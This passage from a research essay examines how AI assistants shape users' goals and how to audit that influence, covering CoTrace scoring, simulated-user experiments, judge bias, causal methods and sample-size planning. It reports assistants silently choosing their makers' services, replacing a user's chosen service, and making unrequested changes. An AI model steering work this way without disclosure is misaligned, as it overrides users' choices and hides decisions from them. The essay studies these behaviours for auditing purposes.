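3. Label influence. Software uses embeddings to find earlier turns that resemble the one in which a requirement appeared. A model then decides whether each action in those turns influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. It also labels later actions that help fulfil the requirement.
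4. Sum the scores. Indirect influence earns 1 to 3 points and direct influence 4 or 5. Actions in the turn that created the requirement get the full 5.

The contribution of speaker p to requirement r in role ρ is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ 1[role(a) = ρ] × I(a → r),

where the sum runs over all of p's actions. I(a → r) is the number of points that action a earns for its influence on r, and the bracket equals 1 if the action has role ρ and 0 if it doesn't. To find out how much the assistant shaped a requirement, in other words, take its shaping actions and add up their points for that requirement. Adding the results for all the requirements gives a total for the conversation.

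Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a day in Lisbon for her father. She says he has a bad knee, so the plan must avoid steep walks, and mentions that he hates queues. The assistant drafts a morning at the aquarium, lunch at a fish restaurant and an afternoon at the tile museum, then asks whether her father tires easily. She replies that he does, so the plan must leave an hour for rest after lunch. The assistant revises the plan and adds that she must book all tickets in advance.

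To keep the arithmetic simple, the table counts at most one shaping action per speaker for each requirement.

| Requirement | Woman | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No steep walks | 5 | 0 |
| An hour's rest after lunch | 5 | 3 |
| All tickets booked in advance | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The assistant gets 3 points for the rest because its question prompted her to ask for it. She gets 2 for the tickets because she had mentioned the queues. The assistant's share of the shaping is therefore 8/20, or 40%, although it created only one of the three requirements.

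The points are a matter of judgment. If the question about tiredness had earned 1 point instead of 3, the assistant's share would be 6/18, or 33%. The formula also adds up actions, so if the assistant hinted twice about resting, at 3 points each, it would get more credit for that requirement than the woman who asked for it.

### Who shaped 638 real conversations

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 English conversations that people had shared publicly from services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Each conversation had at least eight messages and concerned writing, programming, data analysis or planning. Depending on the type of task, models contributed 11% to 26% of the goal shaping and 96% to 99% of the execution.

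Models rarely shaped a conversation's overall goal. They had more influence on the smaller outcomes within it, and the most on individual requirements. In data analysis, they introduced 47% of the requirements, and by the later turns they were adding more than users were. They contributed less in writing and planning. In technical work, they added many requirements that users seldom stated, such as technical constraints and checks for correctness.

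The low share of goal shaping may partly reflect how CoTrace assigns roles. If an assistant introduces a requirement while writing code, the judge may label that action as execution, so its points don't count as shaping. Kim and colleagues observe that assistants often shape goals while carrying out a task. The share of requirements that each side created may therefore be a better guide to who settled the details than the 11% to 26% share of goal shaping.

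These are also conversations that people chose to share, and the models are old (GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the OpenAI conversations, for example). The results describe how people worked with chatbots of that period, and a newer model may propose more or ask more questions.

### How one side prompts the other

Kim and colleagues identified 11 patterns of indirect influence and sorted them into four groups. The examples here are invented.

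- Underspecified intent: one side gives a broad goal or a hint, and the other turns it into a requirement. A user asks for "something relaxed", and the assistant limits the plan to three stops.
- Artifact-triggered elaboration: one side supplies a draft, some data or other material, and the other sees what it needs. A user reads an itinerary and realises that it must include a vegetarian lunch.
- Problem-triggered revision: one side reveals a fault or a difficulty, and the other adds a requirement to fix it.
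- Interactional steering: one side offers options, asks for advice or invites a next step, and the other settles on something specific.

To estimate how common these are, one of the researchers sorted 60 requirements by hand. Of the 30 that users had created, 18 followed a draft or other material from the assistant. Of the 30 that assistants had created, 14 developed a user's broad goal or preference, and 11 came from interactional steering. The samples are small. If they were drawn at random from a much larger set, 18 out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 75%.

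Assistants therefore influenced users most often by showing them something to react to. This resembles the reactive writing that Bhat and colleagues found with autocomplete, but it doesn't always move a project in the assistant's direction. If a draft includes six museums and the user replies that two is the limit, the assistant gets credit for prompting the new requirement, but the user has moved the plan back toward what they wanted. CoTrace counts both corrections and adopted suggestions as indirect influence, although they have opposite effects on the project's direction.

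### What happens when the user is vague

Many people start with a vague request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 programming sessions, in which developers rarely specified tasks at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. To test the effect of vague requests, Kim and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro to simulate both sides of the conversation. The tasks were to write the related-work section of a research paper, plan a trip and analyse a table of data.

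In one condition, the simulated user had instructions to act like someone who doesn't fully know what they want, to hedge, and to reveal one piece of information at a time. In another, the user could guide the assistant with open questions or invitations to continue. Each condition had 96 sessions.

| Simulated user | Requirements created by the assistant |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.65% |
| Asks open questions and invites next steps | 51.47% |
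| Vague | 69.64% |

One user vaguely suggested that two mathematical problems "might be relevant to include". The assistant responded with several firm requirements, including that the section be one flowing narrative without subheadings.

The rise of 39 percentage points probably overstates the effect of vagueness. Kim and colleagues found a rise of 31.8 points in chat sessions and 17.8 in agentic sessions when they analyzed the two separately. An average of those figures would fall between them, so the combined figure probably also reflects a change in how many requirements came from each kind of session.

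CoTrace's counting rule may produce part of the rise. The instructions for extracting requirements exclude wishes that contain words like "ideally" or "maybe", because such wishes aren't binding. Suppose a user sets seven requirements and the assistant sets three, which gives the assistant a 30% share. If the user had said "maybe" before five of the seven, only two would count, and the assistant's share would be 60% even though it had done nothing differently. The example from the related-work task shows that assistants did add requirements of their own, but the percentages don't show how much of the rise comes from those additions and how much from the counting rule.

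Simulated users also differ from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators took the customer's role in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and complained less. If the same is true of planning and writing, the ordinary simulated user probably left the assistant fewer gaps than a person would have, and the vague one may have accepted additions that a person would have refused. Real programmers often object. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, users of Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of their prompts.

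Across the simulated sessions, the number of requirements had essentially no correlation with the quality of the result (r = −0.002). That number includes requirements from both the user and the assistant, so the correlation doesn't directly show whether the assistant setting a larger share of them helps or hurts.

The finished work met 75.1% of the assistants' requirements and 62.7% of the users'. The assistants fully met 35.3% of their requirements in the same turn that introduced them. For example, an assistant might say that a plan needs a river cruise and add one in the same message. Without those cases, the figure for assistants was 61.5%, almost the same as for users, so the original gap is weak evidence that the models served their own aims first.

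### Agents that talk less

In real conversations, the assistant's share of the requirements was much lower when it worked as an agent than when it worked as a chatbot:

| Task | Chat | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.1% | 5.3% |
| Data analysis | 47.0% | 5.6% |
| Planning | 37.7% | 18.4% |

The two sets of conversations came from different users, models and tasks, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison with simulated users. The assistant could use tools without saying anything in the agentic version, but had to send a message before each use in the chat version. Over 288 runs, assistants contributed directly to 24.5% of the requirements in the agentic version and 42.9% in the chat version.

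The paper concludes that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. That follows only if the choices they make are visible in the conversation. An assistant that must explain itself before acting has more opportunities to state a requirement, and one that acts silently may make the same choice without leaving a requirement for CoTrace to find. In the agentic version, 70.8% of the assistants' messages after using a tool mainly reported what they had already done. The experiment is good evidence that a rule about communication changes how much assistants contribute openly, but it doesn't show that silent agents leave more of the choices to the user. (Records of real coding work can help with that question.)

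### Ten people review their own conversations

To find out whether people know who contributed what, Kim and colleagues recruited ten students, all frequent users of AI. Each worked with a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents, reread the conversation, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they and the chatbot had shaped and executed the goal. They then explored CoTrace's analysis of the conversation and repeated the ratings.

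| Rating | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own goal shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's goal shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The largest average change was in how much people thought they had executed. Their ratings of the chatbot's goal shaping fell slightly on average. *Measuring, Inducing, and Exposing Goal-Level AI Contributions in Collaboration*, the project's web page by Kim, Mindel and colleagues, warns that users may underestimate how much AI shaped their work, which fits poorly with this fall. The average change was small because large changes in both directions partly cancelled out. Across the ten people, upward revisions of the chatbot's shaping totalled 6 points and downward ones 10, so some people did give the chatbot more credit than before.

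Even the 1.8-point fall is hard to interpret, because the survey and CoTrace define execution differently. The survey's example of executing a goal was "determining where to go or not to go", whereas CoTrace counts drafting a plan or supplying information as execution. A student who had chosen among the chatbot's suggestions could reasonably rate themselves high at first and low after seeing CoTrace's definition in use. One participant objected that the analysis missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

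Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have anchored on the scores they saw, moving their ratings toward those scores. The researchers did not show anyone altered scores, which would have revealed how strong this effect was. The interviews are some evidence that people learned more than their scores. Nine of the ten interviewees said the analysis helped them notice something new, and several were surprised by decisions they had never explicitly made.

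The evidence is stronger that people misjudge where particular ideas came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people each came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, using a chatbot for half of the ideas. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. The software controlled when the chatbot was available, so the researchers knew the source of every idea without an AI judge.

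A week later, participants saw the sentences again and were asked whether each underlying idea was their own or had come with AI support. For the items they remembered, their estimated accuracy was 92.4% when they had both come up with the idea and written the sentence alone, and 79.3% when they had used AI for both. It was 37.7% when the idea came from the chatbot but they had written the sentence themselves. Since there were only two possible answers, they claimed most of those ideas as their own.

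Participants saw only the sentence, so they may have recognised their own wording and assumed that the idea was theirs too. The same could easily happen outside an experiment, for example to a student who writes an essay around a model's thesis. People's sense of ownership may not help them spot the error either. In a survey by Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, people disowned work when they had only approved an AI's suggestions but still felt they owned it when they had rewritten the suggestions.

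CoTrace can also help outsiders follow a long conversation, but they may disagree about what to do with the result. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used it to review how two students had worked with AI on an assignment. In three of four cases, they changed their estimates of how much a student had relied on AI. But neither changed any grades, and one gave a student a score of 0 while the other gave the same student 100. In *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), Ye makes the related point that a trace can show where AI influence entered but not whether it was legitimate.

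### The judge and the choices it can't see

An AI judge, GPT-5.2, extracted the requirements and labelled the influence behind them. One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. These figures don't account for requirements the judge missed. When the judge got an influence label wrong, it had usually credited the wrong party. In some cases, it gave the user the main credit when the user had given only a broad goal and the assistant had worked out the specific requirement.

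Random errors of this kind make little difference. When Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted 30% of the labels, the assistants' share of goal shaping changed by only 0.7 percentage points. Errors that consistently favour one side are more serious because they don't cancel out. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to choices labelled as another model's, regardless of their true source. A judge might react similarly to the word "assistant" in a conversation. Swapping the speakers' labels and running CoTrace again would be a simple way to check.

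The results can depend heavily on which model is the judge. A small Llama model found about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Two stronger models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a larger Llama model, agreed more closely with GPT-5.2. When they labelled influence on the same set of requirements, they ranked conversations by the user's share of the shaping in much the same order as GPT-5.2 (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82). CoTrace is therefore probably more reliable for comparing conversations than for establishing that an assistant contributed exactly 26%.

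The method's main weakness is that it misses choices the assistant makes without stating them as requirements, and in many projects these make up a large part of the direction. A better judge wouldn't fix this, because the judge's instructions limit requirements to conditions that somebody explicitly stated, and exclude the content of the work, methods of carrying it out and one-off decisions. In the Lisbon example, the assistant chose the aquarium, the fish restaurant and the tile museum, but gets no shaping points for them. If the assistant had stored the rowing club's reservations in a database without mentioning it, that choice wouldn't count either.

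Other methods could catch some of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, checked models' output against lists of plausible requirements, whether or not the prompt had mentioned them. The same approach could show which conditions a travel plan meets without anyone having asked for them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a report that lists the points where a finished collaboration changed direction, including changes caused by a small decision by the model, and separates the human and AI contributions at each point. Such a list could highlight a single decisive choice that would count for little in a total across dozens of requirements, but it can include only choices that left a trace in the record.

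### A large share is not a preference

An assistant that supplies 70% of a project's requirements has contributed a lot, but this doesn't show that it pulled the project toward anything it favours. Suppose an assistant helps two people separately plan a day in Lisbon and supplies 40% of the requirements in each conversation. It might tell both to book tickets in advance, whatever they say about themselves. Or it might suggest booking to the one who hates queues and leave the other's day open because they like to wander. The assistant's share is the same in both cases, but only the first looks like a model preference.

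The share also doesn't show how the project would have turned out without the assistant. Kim and colleagues' participants also planned a trip with another person, which gives a rough comparison. Indirect influence made up 25.3% of the influential remarks in conversations with the chatbot and 14.8% in those between people. But the trips were different, and the human partner was also going on the trip and had their own preferences.

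The requirements that CoTrace attributes to assistants could still be a good place to start looking for preferences. As in the database example, an investigator could repeat the same request with several models, this time varying the simulated user's tastes, and see which additions recur.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models differ in which requirements they add, or at least that older ones did. They compared three versions of GPT-4o on requirements that the prompt left out. The August 2024 version was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. Users who had never asked for skimmable text would have received a different kind of document for the same request after the update.

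## How to audit steering in a real project

To audit an assistant's influence, a team has to find out whether the assistant changed the project, whether the change matches something the assistant favours, and whether the people involved would keep it. Most studies of steering answer only one or two of these questions well.

| Case | Baseline | Unit measured | Causal strength | Link to a model preference | Evidence of endorsement |
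|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, slanted autocomplete | People writing alone; the opposite slant | Sentences and survey answers | Strong | None; experimenters chose the slant | None |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, revised essays | The writer's own revision | Wording and embeddings | Strong for the model's edits, but no writer reviewed them | Moderate | None |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues, edited posts | The post before editing | Opinion score | Strong for the edits; wider effects only simulated | Weak to moderate | None |
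| Ong and Vikati, default tools | None | First tool chosen | None; no users took part | Fairly strong | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, replaced services | The service already in the code | Service used | Strong | Weak | Some, from people who learned of a replacement |
| Catal and colleagues, VIBench | Three control models | Provider used in each file | Strong for differences between models; no users took part | Fairly strong for some models | None |
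| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, Midjourney sketches | No help; image search | Features shared with an example | Strong | None; experimenters chose the example | None |
| Maier and colleagues, rewritten ideas | Working alone; other kinds of AI help | Distance between ideas | Strong | Suggestive | Only a feeling of ownership |
| Kim and colleagues, CoTrace | None for real conversations | Stated requirements | Weak for real conversations | None | A little, from ten interviews |

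No case is strong in all of the last three columns. In studies where people worked with a randomly assigned assistant, the experimenters had usually supplied the slant or the example. The tests that best reveal a model's own defaults had no users, so nobody could accept or refuse those defaults. An audit has to combine the two kinds of study.

### Choices in the conversation and choices in the code

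The CoTrace and VIBench findings on agents seem to conflict. In Kim and colleagues' controlled comparison, assistants contributed a smaller share of the requirements when they could act without speaking than when they had to send a message before each action. Catal and colleagues found that most of the models they tested favoured their makers' services more strongly when working as agents.

The results are compatible because CoTrace counts choices stated in words, while VIBench counts choices found in the code. If an agent stores a rowing club's photos with Google and never mentions it, VIBench records a choice of Google and CoTrace records nothing. If the assistant has to speak first and says that all photos must stay in Google's storage, CoTrace can credit it with a requirement, while VIBench's count stays the same.

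The studies also use different tasks and make different comparisons. VIBench compares agents with models that write one program from one prompt, so neither side involves a conversation. CoTrace's simulated users could reply, and the sessions with compulsory messages were longer, averaging 17.0 turns compared with 13.7. Neither result shows whether agents steer whole projects more than chatbots do.

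Applying both measures to the same sessions would help. Users have the least chance to refuse choices that appear in the files but not in the conversation, so an auditor should save the files at every step along with the messages.

### Changes the user didn't ask for

Another way to find unannounced changes is to ask for one change and measure what else changes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) does this with rewritten texts. *Steerability* is how well a user can direct a model, not how much the assistant influences the work. But the test also measures *side effects*, which are movements away from the direction the user requested.

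Chang and colleagues used fixed formulas to score a text from 0 to 1 on each of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treated a request as an arrow from the original text's scores to the requested scores, and the rewrite as an arrow from the original scores to the new text's scores. The gap between the two arrowheads has a part along the requested direction, called miscalibration, and a part at right angles to it, called the side effect. They divided the miscalibration by the length of the request arrow and the side effect by the length of the rewrite arrow.

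For example, suppose a user asks for a text to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. The increase in difficulty is 0.1 less than requested, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The overall change has a length of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the unrequested change in formality is 0.4, so the side-effect score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Across 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718. A score of about 0.71 means that a text moved as far sideways as it did in the requested direction. The median overstates how much the model changed qualities that nobody mentioned, because each request covered three of the four qualities and the score also penalises changing those three in the wrong proportions. For example, if a user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality and gets 0.6 and 0.2, the score is about 0.45,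 although nothing else changed.

A simpler test avoids this problem. When asked to change only the reading difficulty, Llama 3.3 tended to make harder texts more formal as well. It also made larger errors on requests that moved the two qualities in opposite directions, such as "harder to read and less formal" (median total error 0.535), than on requests that moved them together (0.404). This looks like a model preference, but the study had no human editors for comparison, and they might also make a text more formal when asked to make it harder. The models it tested are also old now.

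Telling a model to change nothing else did not solve the problem. Training a small Llama model to reduce its total error on two qualities cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, but the average side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The rise may not mean that the model got worse, because before training it copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects but doesn't help the user.

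An auditor could ask an assistant to fix one fault in a software project. The auditor would then count the files and outside services the assistant added and measure the change in monthly cost. Repeating the request with other models would show which additions are specific to that assistant.

### When each message depends on the last

The rowing club's volunteer agreed to a database before the assistant proposed logins, and what she said in between may have prompted the assistant to propose them. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of one suggestion, even with thousands of logs.

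An invented example shows why. An assistant suggests a database to many clubs. Afterwards, 60% of the volunteers ask for more features and 40% ask to keep things simple. The assistant then suggests logins to 90% of those who want more features and 15% of those who want simplicity. Among the volunteers who receive this suggestion, 80% of those who want features and 30% of those who want simplicity end up with logins.

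In the logs, 75% of the clubs that received both suggestions have logins. But nearly all of those volunteers had already asked for more features. If the assistant had suggested logins to everybody, the share would have been 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. This calculation is a simple case of the *g-formula*, which *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* applies to writing with a model. For two suggestions a₁ and a₂, with the user's reply l in between, it is

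E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ P(l | a₁) × E[Y | a₁, l, a₂],

where Y is the outcome and the sum runs over the possible replies. The formula weights each reply by how often it follows the first suggestion, whichever suggestion comes next. Comparing only volunteers who gave the same reply would not measure the full effect of suggesting a database, because that suggestion may have changed the reply.

The formula works only if the data include everything that affected both the next suggestion and the outcome. This is more plausible for an AI assistant than for a human adviser, because a model can respond to a user's impatience only if the impatience shows in the model's input. The log would have to contain all of that input, including hidden instructions, files and any memory of earlier sessions. The formula also requires each suggestion to have had some chance of appearing after every history, which is a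 problem because almost every long conversation is unique.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, are more doubtful about logs because people help create the conversations that then influence them. If an experimenter assigns the same rude chatbot to a therapist and an internet troll, the therapist may calm it while the troll makes it ruder, so the two have different conversations. They also warn that the recorded history may miss traits that affect both the later messages and the outcome. That risk seems greatest when researchers replace the full history with a short summary, as they usually must to find comparable cases.

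*Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* compares changes of style instead of exact wording, because people rarely make identical edits but anyone can make a text slightly more formal. The researchers tested the method on data in which they had reversed the link between the type of writing and its formality. Their full adjustment cut the prediction error from 0.353 to 0.219. ChatGPT wrote the altered texts and labelled the outcomes, so the test conditions were artificial. The method estimates the effects of the person's edits, so an auditor would have to reverse the roles to study the assistant's.

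Randomising the suggestions themselves requires fewer assumptions. Fresh and Shin propose choosing certain turns in advance and randomising the assistant's next message at each one. The result applies only to the kinds of conversation that reach those turns. Messages can also differ in several ways at once, so if a suggestion for a database is friendlier than one for a spreadsheet, auditors can't tell whether the database or the tone persuaded people.

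Health researchers already use *micro-randomised trials*, which repeatedly randomise the treatment each participant receives. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) describes HeartSteps, an app to encourage physical activity. Five times a day, the app randomly suggested a walk (probability 0.3), suggested sitting less (probability 0.3), or suggested nothing. The outcome was the number of steps the participant took in the next 30 minutes. Such a trial estimates the immediate effect of a suggestion, averaged over whatever had happened earlier.

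*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 25 psychotherapy students. After each practice conversation with a simulated patient, the software randomly chose one of four review exercises. It did so a median of seven times per student. In the exercises about particular responses, students revised 15 of 17 responses when they saw AI feedback and 5 of 10 when they did not. Ten of those 15 revisions combined the student's words with the AI's.

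An auditor could compare suggestions in a similar way, but this result is fragile. Students completed only 16 of the 88 exercises about particular responses, and those who did may have been more willing to revise. The randomisation was also between conversations, whereas the volunteer's choices all arose within one conversation.

Replaying old conversations with a different model takes fewer resources, but it doesn't measure the same thing. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) altered an assistant's earlier messages in recorded conversations and left the user's messages unchanged. The paper acknowledges that a real user might have replied differently to the altered messages.

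Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. In her example, two models draft usable routine emails equally often, but one is better at difficult emails. That model also more often writes excellent routine drafts, which encourage people to try a difficult email next. Because it receives harder requests, its success rate over two turns is lower, at 81.1% compared with 86.7%. On a fixed set of emails, it would do at least as well as the other model. The live comparison is the relevant one for steering, because a change in what people ask for is part of the effect.

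Longer conversations don't necessarily give more precise estimates. In Li's simplified mathematical model, extra turns improve precision if small differences fade as the user and the assistant respond to each other, but make the estimate noisier if those differences grow.

### The audit, step by step

1. Record the users' aims before they open the assistant. The volunteer would write down what the page must do, what it may cost and who will look after it, and which matters she has no view on. Asking later is unreliable because people's views may have shifted by then, as they did with the slanted autocomplete. It also matters who moved. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's opinions and those of personalised chatbots became much closer during conversations, but mainly because the chatbots changed position. Writing down an aim may itself make people stick to it, so it would be worth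 omitting this step for a random subset of users.

2. List the open choices. For each one, write down the realistic options and how to recognise them in the finished work. The list should include matters that may never come up in conversation, such as where the data will be stored. Somebody who doesn't know what the models tend to favour should write it.

3. Randomise. The simplest version gives each project to assistant A, assistant B or no assistant. Alternatively, software can decide by chance at each listed choice which model's suggestion to show, or whether to show one. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes a platform called Pairit that can randomly assign human or AI partners and vary the AI's instructions while they edit shared work. An agent would have to pause at the listed choices. The options should all be safe, since nobody needs an experiment in which half the clubs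 store passwords as plain text.

Users should also decide on each suggestion separately. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 130 students had to accept or reject each of eight AI suggestions for a piece of writing. Half of them also had to give reasons. Another group could accept or reject everything at once, and the researchers did not analyse which suggestions that group chose. Separate decisions give better data, but they probably make people more careful than usual, so the audit may understate everyday steering.

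4. Find out what each model favours without the users. Give it the same projects many times with the choices left open, and vary the wording and the order of any options. Record its favoured option for each choice before anyone examines the users' projects. Otherwise, it's tempting to decide that the model favoured whatever the teams ended up with.

5. Score the results blind. The scorers should see the finished work without the assistant's name or any comments that would reveal it, and two people should score a sample independently. They also need to settle on a measure in advance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) had 47 people write with and without an AI suggestion. Seeing it made their texts more similar to the AI's in vocabulary and sentence structure, but the increase in similarity of meaning was not statistically significant. A team that could pick its measure afterwards could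 report either result.

6. Ask the users later whether they would keep each choice. Show them the alternatives with their costs, in random order and without saying which one the assistant proposed. Include choices that the assistant didn't influence, because people reverse some decisions whenever they think again. If users would change 20% of the assistant's choices and 18% of the others, the assistant probably isn't the main cause of their regret.

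### How many projects are enough?

For each choice, the auditor records whether the team ended up with the option that assistant A favours. Suppose the true rate is 55% with A and 40% with B, as in the database example. The usual formula for the number of choices needed in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ = 0.55, p₂ = 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.475. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 173 choices per group. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 15 would take about nine times as many.

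This assumes that every choice is independent, but a team that stores its data with Google has a good reason to use Google's logins too. Catal and colleagues allowed for this by keeping all the files from one run together when they estimated their uncertainty. If each project contains m choices with a correlation of ρ between them, the number of choices needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten choices per project and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so each group needs about 485 choices, or 49 projects with A and 49 with B. The 0.2 is only an assumption, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise the number to 96 projects per group.

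Randomising at each choice can require far fewer projects. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* explains that micro-randomised trials need fewer people because participants serve as their own controls. If each project gets five suggestions from A and five from B, differences between teams largely cancel out, and the required number of choices is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, about 139 choices per assistant would be enough, which takes 28 projects instead of 98.

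That saving depends on one choice not affecting the next. If A's database suggestion leads a team to accept B's matching login service, the comparison will count part of A's influence as B's. Randomising whole projects is safer when early choices constrain later ones, and it also measures their combined effect. For trials that randomise repeatedly, *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) gives a more exact way to calculate sample sizes for yes-or-no outcomes.

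### Why one project's log rarely settles the matter

A team with a single project has perhaps ten choices to examine. Suppose six match what the assistant favours, and similar teams without this assistant would choose the favoured option 40% of the time. Six or more matches would then occur by chance in about one project in six. The chance falls below 5% only for eight or more matches, and an assistant that raised the rate to 55% would produce that many in only about one project in ten. Even these figures assume that the ten choices are independent and that the 40% is known, and the team can't get the 40% from a log.

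Resemblance between the assistant's suggestions and the finished work doesn't by itself show that the assistant steered the work. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, a measure of shared vocabulary averaged 0.108 when people had seen the AI's suggestion and 0.093 when they hadn't. Most of the overlap occurred even without the suggestion, because people writing about the same subject use many of the same words.

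The team can use a log to answer some narrower questions. If the user had already chosen a free framework for speech and the assistant replaced it while fixing a bug, the earlier code is a good enough baseline. The team can also run the assistant fifty times from the same saved version of the project, then do the same with other models. If the assistant proposes logins in 48 runs and the others seldom do, the proposal reflects a tendency of that model. The team still wouldn't know whether the volunteer would have added logins on her own.

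## What counts as acceptable influence

An audit can show that an assistant changed a project's direction and that its users would reverse some of the changes. Deciding whether the assistant should have made those changes requires a standard. People use several, and an assistant can meet one while failing another. Three invented cases help to compare them.

- The rowing club's volunteer asks for a program that adds up the members' fees. The assistant includes a check for duplicate payments and mentions it in its reply.
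- She asks for a photo gallery. The assistant stores the photos with a cloud service that belongs to its maker, and doesn't tell her.
- A student drafts an essay arguing that money makes people happy. He accepts a dozen suggestions, one at a time, and the finished essay takes no side.

### Choices the user left open

Nobody who asks for a program specifies every detail. The volunteer didn't say how to round the totals or what to do about a missing name, so the assistant has to decide, and it seems fair to treat her silence as permission. People give builders and copy editors much the same freedom. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company expects its agents to fill in details while limiting side effects. Many users want this. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *HumanAgencyBench*, a set of tests for AI assistants, that experienced users may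 know their request is ambiguous and still prefer a complete answer rather than a clarifying question.

The standard is also easy to apply, because an auditor can compare the request with the result. Gemini's replacement of Dragonfly, for example, fails the standard.

However, people may leave a choice open because they don't care, haven't thought about it, or think the answer is too obvious to mention. The volunteer may have had a view about who should look after her booking page even though she didn't say so.

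The assistant also influences which choices seem open. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, argues that assistants steer people through the questions they ask and the options they show, even though the user makes the final decision. His example is an assistant that, when asked for a restaurant, asks about meat or fish, style and budget. Similarly, an assistant that asks the volunteer which database she wants leaves out the option of a spreadsheet. Banchio thinks this guidance works very well when the assistant's aims match the user's, but he worries about companies that earn money from advertising or from longer conversations.

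Limiting the permission to choices that are easy to undo would remove some of the difficulty. OpenAI's guidance on side effects partly does this by favouring reversible actions that are proportionate to the task and unlikely to surprise the user badly.

### Visible influence that works through reasons

Philosophers who write about manipulation tend to care more about how an influence works than where it leads. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, cite Luc Bovens, Robert Noggle and Seana Shiffrin in warning that language models could undermine people's autonomy by deceiving them or bypassing their rational capacities. On this view, an assistant may argue for a database, however strongly, provided the volunteer can see that it is arguing and can weigh what it says. This explains why it is acceptable to talk someone out of storing passwords as plain text, and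 why the slanted autocomplete's hidden instructions were wrong.

Some definitions of manipulation fit AI models poorly. Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator thinks they ought to be. This definition depends on the manipulator's intentions, whereas a model preference is only a measured tendency. Bovens proposed a more practical test in 2009 for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make one option more likely. Under his test, a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge as it happens. An auditor can check this without knowing anybody's intentions, but the answer may depend on who is watching. For example, a programmer would find the cloud service's name in the photo gallery's code, but the volunteer wouldn't know where to look.

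Making influence visible also takes up the user's attention. An agent may make hundreds of small choices in an afternoon, and if it explained them all, most people would stop reading and approve everything. Visible reasons can also give an unfair picture because the user can't see what was left out, as happened to people who wrote with the slanted autocomplete.

### Endorsement on reflection

Where an idea came from may matter less than whether the person, knowing the alternatives, wants to keep it. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view of autonomy in the 1970s and 1980s, holding that people are self-governing when they can step back from their desires and identify with the ones they act on. If the volunteer learns the drawbacks of logins, looks at the spreadsheet version and still prefers logins, the influence is acceptable by this standard, no matter who proposed them.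 The standard also allows for help that people don't enjoy at the time, as when a student is annoyed to hear that his thesis is weak but is grateful the next day.

But the assistant may have changed the person who does the reflecting. Someone whose memory of their earlier views has shifted, as happened with the slanted autocomplete, will sincerely endorse the result. Dworkin therefore required that the reflection be free of manipulation. That is reasonable, but we can't apply this standard without first deciding which influences count as manipulative.

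Reflection also takes time. Nobody will review a hundred choices alongside their alternatives, so a team could do this only for a sample, or for the few choices that would be hard to reverse.

### Resemblance to fair deliberation

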